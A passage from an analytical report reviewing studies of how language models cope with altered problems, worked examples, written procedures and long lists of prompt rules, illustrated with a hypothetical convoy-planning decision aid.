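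Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on many similar problems in which the extra detail called for subtraction. In the Bayesian account, subtraction would then have a high prior, but examples that ignore irrelevant details should overcome it. The researchers gave the models eight solved problems as examples, each with an irrelevant detail. Llama3-8b's score stayed the same, and Phi-3, another small model, scored slightly lower. In the three-task calculation, six examples were enough to make even task C the most probable. Perhaps each example gave these models much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, or perhaps they recognised the task but could not carry it out reliably. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

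These percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier and are not estimates for 2026 models. Planning benchmarks that rename familiar objects apply the same idea to problems closer to those a decision aid handles.

### Altered medical questions

Medicine is a useful field for such tests because models score highly on its standard questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 95.84 per cent of questions correctly on MedQA, a widely used multiple-choice set. A model could reach such a score partly by recognising common patterns.

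Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to disrupt those patterns by replacing the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this option was the right answer in 68 of the altered questions. Six models answered these 68 questions in both forms, and all six did worse on the altered ones.

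| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost the fewest questions. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each lost between 18 and 25.

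The altered questions take more knowledge to answer than the originals, so Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model which truly reasoned would score the same on both because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. A model can answer an original question by rating the correct option above the rest, but to answer the altered version it has to rule out every remaining option. A careful student who knew the best treatment but was unsure about the second best could also lose marks, though the study had no human participants and so cannot show how many. Even so, some of the losses are too large to dismiss, especially that of Llama 3.3, whose score fell from about 81 to 43 per cent.

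Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote new questions instead of altering old ones. They wanted to provoke the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habit formed on earlier problems keeps someone from seeing a better solution to the present one. Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions and uses three devices:

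- A familiar cue appears beside a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one question, a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which often leads to a brain bleed in exam questions, but this patient has no brain.
- The usual treatment looks plausible, but the question lacks the information to justify it. The right answer is to find out more, an option that 53 of the questions offer.
- A measurement is near the level at which doctors normally act, but the patient's circumstances make that level the wrong one to use.

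Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on the questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48. When one question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Kim and colleagues ran each question fifteen times, changing the patient's age by a few days each time. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, so their consistency made them look more reliable than they were. Staff who ask a decision aid the same question several times and get the same answer could be misled.

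The models in both studies were at least a year and a half old by October 2026. *MedEinst* (2026), which sets similar traps with pairs of diagnoses, provides some evidence on newer ones. It classifies the errors of three models, including GPT-5, by how they handled the evidence that should have changed the diagnosis. Sometimes a model never mentioned this evidence, and sometimes it noted the evidence but chose the most common diagnosis anyway. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented a medical mechanism to reconcile the evidence with the wrong diagnosis. A clinician would have more trouble catching that error than an omission, because the answer appears to account for the evidence.

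*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports on MR-Bench, whose tasks include choosing procedures and filling in missing medications. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 64.1 per cent. This is lower than its MedQA score, but the tasks may simply be harder. Comparing models on the same test avoids that problem. Several models with additional medical training had improved on exam-style questions but did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from. Their practice on the familiar format did not carry over to MR-Bench and may have made them worse at it.

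The stage at which a tool gives advice matters too. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study from April 2026 in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing the details of each case step by step. According to Technology Networks, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses to test. Because the cases were ordinary, the study is not evidence about altered problems, but it fits models' difficulty with mARC-QA questions whose right answer was to find out more.

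### Unclear questions and human error

A model's failure on an altered question means less if the question is unclear or if people fail on it too. The kiwi problem may be somewhat unclear. Schoolbook problems rarely include pointless details, so a reader may reasonably suppose that the small kiwis matter, though the final question is only how many kiwis Oliver has. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with what they would expect of a grade-school pupil, which is a weaker standard than real pupils' scores.

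In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the clinician who checked the 100 altered questions removed 32 of them. This suggests that swapping an answer can easily produce a faulty question, and without the check the models would have lost marks unfairly. The remaining 68 questions are more trustworthy, but they depend on one clinician's judgement.

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) compared people with GPT-3. They asked one group of people for plans to achieve 28 goals, from washing dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. A second group planned for the same goals but could not use the most common noun in the first group's plans, and a third group could not use any of the nouns from those plans. If the first group usually used a rope, for example, the later groups had to plan without one. In a parallel task, people explained 28 unusual events. GPT-3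 received the same prompts, and raters who did not know the source of each answer scored them all from 1 to 7.

People's answers also got worse under the restrictions, slightly for plans and more clearly for explanations. GPT-3's answers declined more at each step, and people scored higher in every condition. Collins and colleagues had removed GPT-3's most garbled answers, which should have raised its scores. This is good evidence that unusual constraints hurt GPT-3 more than they hurt people. But GPT-3 is six years old, and we can't infer from the size of its disadvantage how a current model would do.

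Kim and colleagues examined the 20 mARC-QA questions that most of their physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent on these, against 36 per cent for the physicians. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73 per cent, and the published averages imply about 52 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The model therefore did about as well on the questions the physicians found hard as on the rest. Part of this contrast comes from the selection itself, since grouping the questions that physicians missed lowers their score on that group and raises it on the others. But the contrast also suggests that the model and the physicians often had trouble with different questions.

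To test for ambiguity, Kim and colleagues examined how consistently DeepSeek-R1 answered the same 20 questions. It was consistently right on 45 per cent, consistently wrong on 40 per cent and inconsistent on the rest. They argue that flawed questions would have produced more inconsistency. This argument addresses vague wording better than a mistaken answer key, because a model could consistently choose a correct answer that the key marked wrong. They also reviewed the eight questions that both the model and most physicians missed and found no systematic fault, although they had written the questions themselves.

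The physicians who took the test scored 66 per cent, so it is hard for people too. That is not enough to dismiss the models' lower scores, since three physicians had reviewed each question and a majority considered it fair for a new medical graduate. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice. DeepSeek-R1's score of 52 per cent therefore measures how it handles deliberate traps, and its error rate on a clinic's usual patients could be much lower.

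## Do examples and procedures in a prompt carry over to new cases?

Developers often respond to a model's weak spots by adding solved cases, the reasoning behind them, or a step-by-step procedure to the prompt. The convoy planner's prompt, for example, includes two finished tables, both for two-way bridges. Its developer presumably hopes the model will learn from them how to schedule trucks, not only how to fill in a table.

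A demonstration can fail to help with a new case for at least three reasons:

- **Copying the form.** The model reproduces the layout and wording of the example without the calculation behind it. The planner returns twelve neat lines with times that clash.
- **Accumulated error.** The model follows the right procedure but occasionally slips, and a longer task gives it more chances to do so.
- **The wrong procedure.** The model carries out a procedure competently, but the case needs a different one. The planner schedules a single-lane bridge by the rules for a two-way bridge.

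The remedies differ. Software that checks every step would catch many slips, but it would pass a plan that follows the wrong procedure faithfully.

### Worked examples and larger problems

A chain-of-thought prompt gets a model to write out intermediate steps, either by including worked reasoning in its examples or by asking the model to think step by step. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested such prompts on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in sequence. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems asked for stacks of three to twenty.

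| What the prompt adds to the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| A request to think step by step | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Solved single-stack examples, without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| An example that explains why each move is valid | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| A worked procedure for any block problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
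| A worked procedure for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

These are the shares of 261 single-stack problems that each model solved. A worked procedure helped a lot, but with every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked reasoning helps only when it is highly specific to the problem, but their results only partly support this. A general procedure, which puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks, helped GPT-4 nearly as much as a narrower one and helped Claude 3 Opus more. But it helped little on the full range of block problems, where the models also had to take existing towers apart.

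None of the prompts included examples of tall stacks, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from the mismatch and how much from the extra length. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind varied the size of both the examples and the test problems. When they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 70 solved problems with three to seven blocks, it solved 36.3 per cent of problems with eight or nine. When the 70 examples also had eight or nine blocks, it solved only 18.4 per cent. The smaller examples carried over to the larger problems and worked better than examples of matching size.

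Bohnet and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on a delivery puzzle, in which trucks and aircraft carry packages between cities. After 30 examples with one or two packages, the model solved 56.4 per cent of problems of that size but 11.3 per cent of those with three to five packages. The difficulty of the larger problems explains the low score better than the mismatch between examples and problems does, because the model solved only 8.0 per cent of the larger problems when the 30 examples were also of the larger size.

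Stechly and colleagues' results are compatible with the block results that Bohnet and colleagues present as evidence against them, because going from seven blocks to eight or nine is a much smaller change than going from three to twenty. When Bohnet and colleagues changed a smaller Gemini model's weights by fine-tuning it on problems with three to seven blocks, it solved 81.6 per cent of problems with eight or nine blocks and 34.2 per cent of those with eight to twenty. The same model solved 67 per cent of problems with eight to twenty blocks after training on problems of that size.

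### What a model takes from an example

Stechly and colleagues found a clear case of transfer in a simpler task. The model reads a list of people who each flip a coin or leave it alone, and must determine whether the coin is still heads up. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on lists of up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90 per cent at 31 people.

The examples may not have taught GPT-4-Turbo much. It answered 98.9 per cent of all the coin questions correctly with sound examples, 96.8 per cent with examples containing incorrect reasoning, and 95.7 per cent with no examples, just a request to think step by step. It could probably already track the flips and needed only a cue to write out its steps. A similar explanation would fit COA-GPT, which produced usable plans despite the errors in its worked example.

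In another task, GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a series of words. Examples helped with short series but not with long ones. Its wrong answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number, as one would expect if the model had copied the form of a correct answer. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes the same pattern in the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. Several major models imitated the style of the worked examples but often missed the solution.

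Examples can also teach a model a task it is unlikely to have been trained on. Stechly and colleagues invented a rule in which a word's place in a series decides which of its letters to take, so the third word supplies its third letter. Adding examples to the prompt was enough to raise GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on these problems from 1.8 per cent to 26 per cent, though that is still far too unreliable for a planner.

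To test for accumulated error, Stechly and colleagues used long bracketed sums in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 different one-step calculations can occur. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right, yet worked examples still did not enable GPT-4-Turbo to solve long sums reliably. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulated error was not the cause. Their check rules out arithmetic errors, but a long sum also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression accurately, and it could make mistakes in either step.

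In the same experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's score with worked examples rose from 50.4 to 69.3 per cent when the prompt explained that all intermediate answers were single digits. Developers may therefore gain more by stating a constraint than by leaving the model to infer it.

### Examples of a slightly different task

Many tools act step by step and observe the result of each action. ReAct, a widely used prompting method for such tools, shows the model two solved examples that alternate short notes of reasoning with actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed one feature of these examples at a time to find out which features mattered. They ran their tests in AlfWorld, a text simulation of a household with six kinds of task, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet or heating some food.

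| Change to the two examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| Notes replaced by an uninformative stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One example from a different kind of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from a different kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

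The three GPT models did about as well or better when a stock phrase replaced the notes of reasoning. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning does not explain ReAct's success. But Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell by almost half, an exception they pass over too quickly. They ran GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 tasks, so small differences in those models' results could be due to chance, but Claude's fall of 16 successes is harder to dismiss.

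The similarity between the examples and the task mattered far more. When both examples came from another kind of task, no model succeeded more than 7 per cent of the time. Some of these failures may be due to missing commands. The basic ReAct prompt contains only a one-line instruction and the two examples, so it may not include every command the new task requires. A model shown only how to put things down might correctly plan to heat the food but fail to produce the right command. Missing commands are probably not the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus also received instructions on how to write actions and still succeeded only 6.6 per cent of the time.

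Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere, then asked it to put two objects there. The examples contained every command it needed, and it only had to repeat the procedure, but its success rate fell from 52 to 9 per cent. The model may have stopped after one object, as in the examples, or lost track of the task while searching for the second. The success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

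When the examples used synonyms for words in the task and simulator, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5-Turbo almost always failed, while GPT-3.5-Instruct was unaffected. A model that copied "cupboard" into its command would have named an object that the simulator did not have. The equivalent in the convoy planner would be an example that uses "north bridge" where the database has "Bridge 1".

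Adding examples of other tasks did little harm as long as the prompt also included a relevant one. When Verma and colleagues supplied one example of each of the six kinds of task, with the relevant one last, the three models that could accept a prompt that long scored about as well as before. A developer can therefore put several kinds of case into one prompt, but the results give no reason to expect good performance on a kind the prompt leaves out.

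### Controlled shifts in small models

Verma and colleagues knew how far each task was from the examples in the prompt, but not how far it was from anything in the models' training text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed this uncertainty by training their own models on artificial text made of short letter strings and two operations on them. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the steps.

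Zhao and colleagues found that a model got every answer right on pairs of operations from its training. They then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. The model had practised making this move once, as part of other pairs, but it got only 0.01 per cent of the answers right, even though its written reasoning was correct every time.

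The reverse also happened when a model trained on only one order of two steps was tested on the other order. Its answers were always right, but its steps were always wrong because it wrote out the order it knew. The answers were right because both orders give the same result. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN whether the letters are replaced before or after the first one is moved to the end. Neither model's explanation was a good guide to its answer. Staff who check a decision aid's plan by reading its reasoning could be misled in the same way.

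Changes in length and format also hurt performance. After training on strings of four letters, models failed on strings of three or five, and they tended to add or drop letters to get back to the usual length. Models trained only on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting a stray symbol into a question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the named operations hurt it more than changes to the surrounding words.

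Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. If a model's loss (its measure of error) on any question is at most *B*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2*BΔ* + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *Δ* measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound limits how bad performance can get, so it does not prove that performance must fall. It also becomes uninformative when *Δ* reaches one half, because 2*BΔ* is then at least *B*, and the loss could never exceed *B* anyway. For an entirely new pair of operations *Δ* is 1. The case for brittleness therefore rests on the experiments.

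Those experiments support only cautious conclusions about commercial models. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch on a narrow set of operations. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, models trained on few tasks relied on those tasks, while models trained on many moved towards a general method. A network trained on two operations may likewise have had too few to learn a general method. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data, but training on such narrow data may itself have made those models more rigid.

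The failure was also easy to repair. In a further round of training, the model quickly learned to handle the previously unseen combinations, even though they made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data. The model was therefore capable of learning them, but its original training had not required it to. Developers who can only edit the prompt cannot use this remedy.

### Supplying the whole procedure

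A written procedure leaves less for the model to infer than an example does. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The procedure is short. To move *N* disks, move the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the *N* − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves therefore satisfies

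M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with 25 attempts at each number of disks. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon solved none. The researchers then added pseudocode for the solution to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

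Critics replied that the models probably knew this procedure already, since it is a standard textbook exercise, so the prompt gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues answered with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces must change places. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. But the pseudocode in their appendix tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the right moves. Only the Hanoi test supplied a procedure that needs no search, and the models had probably seen that one in training. The experiment is good evidence that these models could not carry out a long procedure reliably, but it provides much less evidence on whether a model can learn an unfamiliar procedure from its prompt.

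### Impossible puzzles and output limits

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. One of its objections is plainly right, that Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing on unsolvable cases of a third puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without any actor meeting a rival agent unprotected, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper. The main result for this puzzle survives, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Accumulated error is unlikely to explain failure on such a short task, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models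 had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

Lawsen also argues that the models reached the token limit, or stopped early because they expected to reach it. At about 10 tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the experiments' 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out 25 times within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write.

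Some models did abbreviate their answers. Lawsen quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the same puzzle, reports that they never cut their output short. Shojaee and colleagues also found that failed answers for eight disks usually contained an illegal move by about move 40 or 50. If a model had only stopped early, its list of moves would have been correct but incomplete.

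### Can small slips explain the collapse?

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the model can still follow the procedure and is just as accurate on each move. A perfect solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so if each move is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *q* raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1. Each extra disk roughly squares that chance. A model that solves seven disks 80 per cent of the time would solve eight 64 per cent of the time, nine 41 per cent, ten 17 per cent and eleven 3 per cent. Lawsen similarly calculates that a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per token would complete a 10,000-token answer without error only about 37 per cent of the time.

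The positions of the first errors suggest that this isn't the full explanation. If the first error with eight disks typically comes at around move 50, Claude gets about 2 per cent of its moves wrong. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 53 per cent of the time, but it was nearly perfect at that size. So the error rate per move must rise as the puzzle grows, possibly because each added disk nests the procedure one level deeper and the model has to keep track of more unfinished steps at once.

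Shojaee and colleagues tested another version of the explanation, that choosing tokens at random causes the errors. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to pick the most probable token every time, it failed every attempt at the eight-disk puzzle. With random choice, it had solved 18.2 per cent.

After making an error, a model may continue as if the error had not occurred. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an answer from a small model, Qwen3-4B, to a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. The model makes 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. The answer continues with 40 more invalid moves and, at move 63, falsely states that all the disks have arrived. Two of the three causes are present here. An execution error spoiled the plan, and the model then copied the form of a successful ending.

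### Letting software keep track

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so the puzzle size at which it failed is a poor guide to where a current model would fail. Which part of the work the model should do is a more lasting question. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompt and compares ways of carrying it out. In one, the model keeps its whole history in view, while in another it receives only the current position and returns a single move and the resulting position. The second arrangement prevents errors caused by a long and confusing history. But if the model returns a wrong position, the next step starts from it, with no earlier record to expose the mistake. Having ordinary code outside the model calculate the new position would remove this risk.

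Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, instead of listing the moves themselves. The four models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and programs for this puzzle are common in public code, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues object that this test doesn't measure whether a model can follow the steps itself.

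That objection matters for a theory of how models reason, but much less for a decision aid, since a dispatcher doesn't care whether the model or a program worked out the timetable. A convoy planner could have the model write down the constraints and a scheduling program work out the timetable, which would remove most execution errors. The model would still have to recognise that a single-lane bridge needs a constraint on opposing traffic. Without that constraint, the program could schedule convoys to cross in opposite directions at the same time, even if it made no errors of its own.

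## Why does adding more instructions stop helping?

When a decision aid mishandles a case, its developer usually adds a rule to the prompt. For example, if a convoy planner sends two trucks onto a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, the developer adds a paragraph about single-lane bridges. The first few additions often help a lot. Later ones help less because they cover rarer cases and the model has more rules to follow at once.

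### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose ten conditions matter to the convoy planner, such as the state of the bridges, the fuel supply and the weather, and each is either normal or abnormal. They can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A developer who writes one rule for each abnormal condition and one for each pair has written 55 rules. Including the case where everything is normal, the prompt covers 56 of the 1,024 combinations.

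Those 56 can still make up most of the cases, because most days are fairly normal. If each condition is abnormal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that no more than *m* of them are abnormal is

Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to m,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* conditions out of ten.

| The prompt has a rule for | Number of rules | Cases covered if p = 5% | Cases covered if p = 20% |
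|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions only | 0 | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Each single abnormality | 10 | 91.4% | 37.6% |
| Each pair as well | 55 | 98.8% | 67.8% |
| Each group of three as well | 175 | 99.9% | 87.9% |

When *p* is 5 per cent, each of the first ten rules covers about one case in 32. Each rule for a pair covers about one in 600, and each rule for a group of three about one in 11,000. When *p* is 20 per cent, even 175 rules miss about one case in eight.

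Assuming that the conditions are independent overstates the prompt's coverage, since one storm can close bridges, delay fuel and cut the phone lines on the same day. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and each condition is abnormal 32 per cent of the time on stormy days and 2 per cent of the time on other days. The average is still 5 per cent, but the 55 rules now cover 93.2 per cent of cases instead of 98.8. Nearly all the uncovered cases fall on stormy days, when the rules cover only a third of cases.

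These percentages cover only the conditions the developer listed. The truce that opens one bridge to one company's drivers is not one of the ten, so none of the 1,024 combinations includes it. If one unlisted condition were abnormal 5 per cent of the time, true coverage would fall from 98.8 to 93.9 per cent, but the developer would still calculate 98.8.

In another respect, the calculation overstates the problem. Many pairs of abnormalities need no rule of their own. If one bridge is closed and another has a low weight limit, a model that follows the two separate rules will plan correctly. If no abnormalities interacted, ten rules would cover all 1,024 combinations. But some do interact, as when a fuel shortage and a long detour are each manageable but together leave trucks stranded. A model may also use its training to handle a case the prompt doesn't cover, as it might with the single-lane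 bridge. The table therefore shows what the prompt covers, and the tool could fail in fewer cases than the prompt leaves out.

### Following every rule at once

A rule helps only if the model follows it, and the chance of following every rule falls as rules are added. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *q*, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability *qⁿ*. With 200 rules and 99 per cent compliance on each, that probability is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To follow all 200 rules in nine answers out of ten, the model would have to follow each one about 99.95 per cent of the time.

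The figure of 13 per cent is rough. If all the errors fell in the same few answers, 99 per cent of answers would follow every rule, but if the errors were spread as widely as possible, none would. The formula also assumes that all 200 rules apply every time, but a rule about single-lane bridges doesn't apply when every bridge is normal. If only ten of the 200 apply to a case, the chance of following all ten is about 90 per cent.

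Instructions also differ in difficulty. When Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), it always supplied a title when told to, but met an exact character count only 62 per cent of the time. Unless other instructions make the count easier to meet, the model can't follow every instruction in a prompt that includes it more than 62 per cent of the time, however reliably it follows the rest.

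The best-known test of how well models follow many rules at once uses easy rules, each of which is to include a particular word. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect with lists of up to 150 words or more, then declined. Other models declined steadily from the start, and the scores of some small models fell sharply even with short lists. With 500 words, the best score was 68 per cent. Models mostly left words out rather than using a near variant, and with around 150 to 200 words they were more likely to miss those later in the list.

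Newer models have overtaken those results. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a repeat of the test by a company that sells software for monitoring AI tools. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list, and GPT-5.5 still included about 99 per cent of the words at 5,000, with one dip on the way. (At that length, 99 per cent leaves about 50 words out, so few reports can have satisfied every rule.)

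*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from a different test of GPT-5.5. The test combined up to twelve rules from 36 kinds, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter or making each sentence longer than the last, and software checked every answer. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, but when given seven rules it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

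The same model can therefore include thousands of required words and fail on seven rules of other kinds, so a single limit on the number of instructions is of little use to a developer. Vasileva found that as more rules were added, compliance fell most for rules that a model must keep track of throughout its answer. Models met an exact sentence count every time when it was the only rule, but 54 per cent of the time across all the tests. For a forbidden word, the rate fell from 98 to 90 per cent. A ban on two trucks meeting on a bridge is more like the sentence count, because every line of the schedule can break it. However, some of Vasileva's rules are word games, and a model's trouble with palindromes is weak evidence of how it would handle weight limits.

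Vasileva also checked whether errors are independent. The average score for a pair of rules was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rules always fail together. The pairs that did tend to fail together mostly depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to the number of sentences. The pattern also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1 per cent of individual rules and satisfied all the rules in 39.4 per cent of answers. The closeness of these figures suggests that its errors often occurred together. About half of its answers lacked the tags marking the start and end of the answer, so many may have failed several rules for that one reason.

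In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested whether compliance stays constant as rules are added. Each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words.

| Essays that satisfied every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
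|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as at 10, and its errors had been independent, about 77 per cent of its essays would have satisfied all 40, but only 24 per cent did. So the formula with a fixed *q* can give too high an estimate. Part of the decline may come from the task itself, because any writer would find it harder to fit more required words into an essay of limited length.

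In Vasileva's tests, having models plan before writing did not raise the number of rules they could handle. Having them check and revise their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two.

### Length without missing information

Each new rule also makes the prompt longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer inputs hurt performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, unrelated essays in the middle, and the question at the end. Separately, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

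Du and colleagues used essays as filler to lengthen multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space. Even when they blocked a Llama model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question remained, it lost 19.6 percentage points on school arithmetic at 30,000 tokens. They link this to a bias towards certain positions in the input, which models acquire in training. If that explanation is right, a very long prompt is a distribution shift whatever it contains.

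Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, roughly the length of 200 40-token rules, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the arithmetic problems and about 2 on the multiple-choice ones. Gemini 2.0 did better on arithmetic with the blank space than without it. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 also became less reliable as inputs grew.

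Du and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those facts. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the arithmetic score of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. A planner could similarly pick out the rules that apply to today's situation before scheduling the trucks. But it would have to pick the right rules, a step that Du and colleagues had made as easy as possible.

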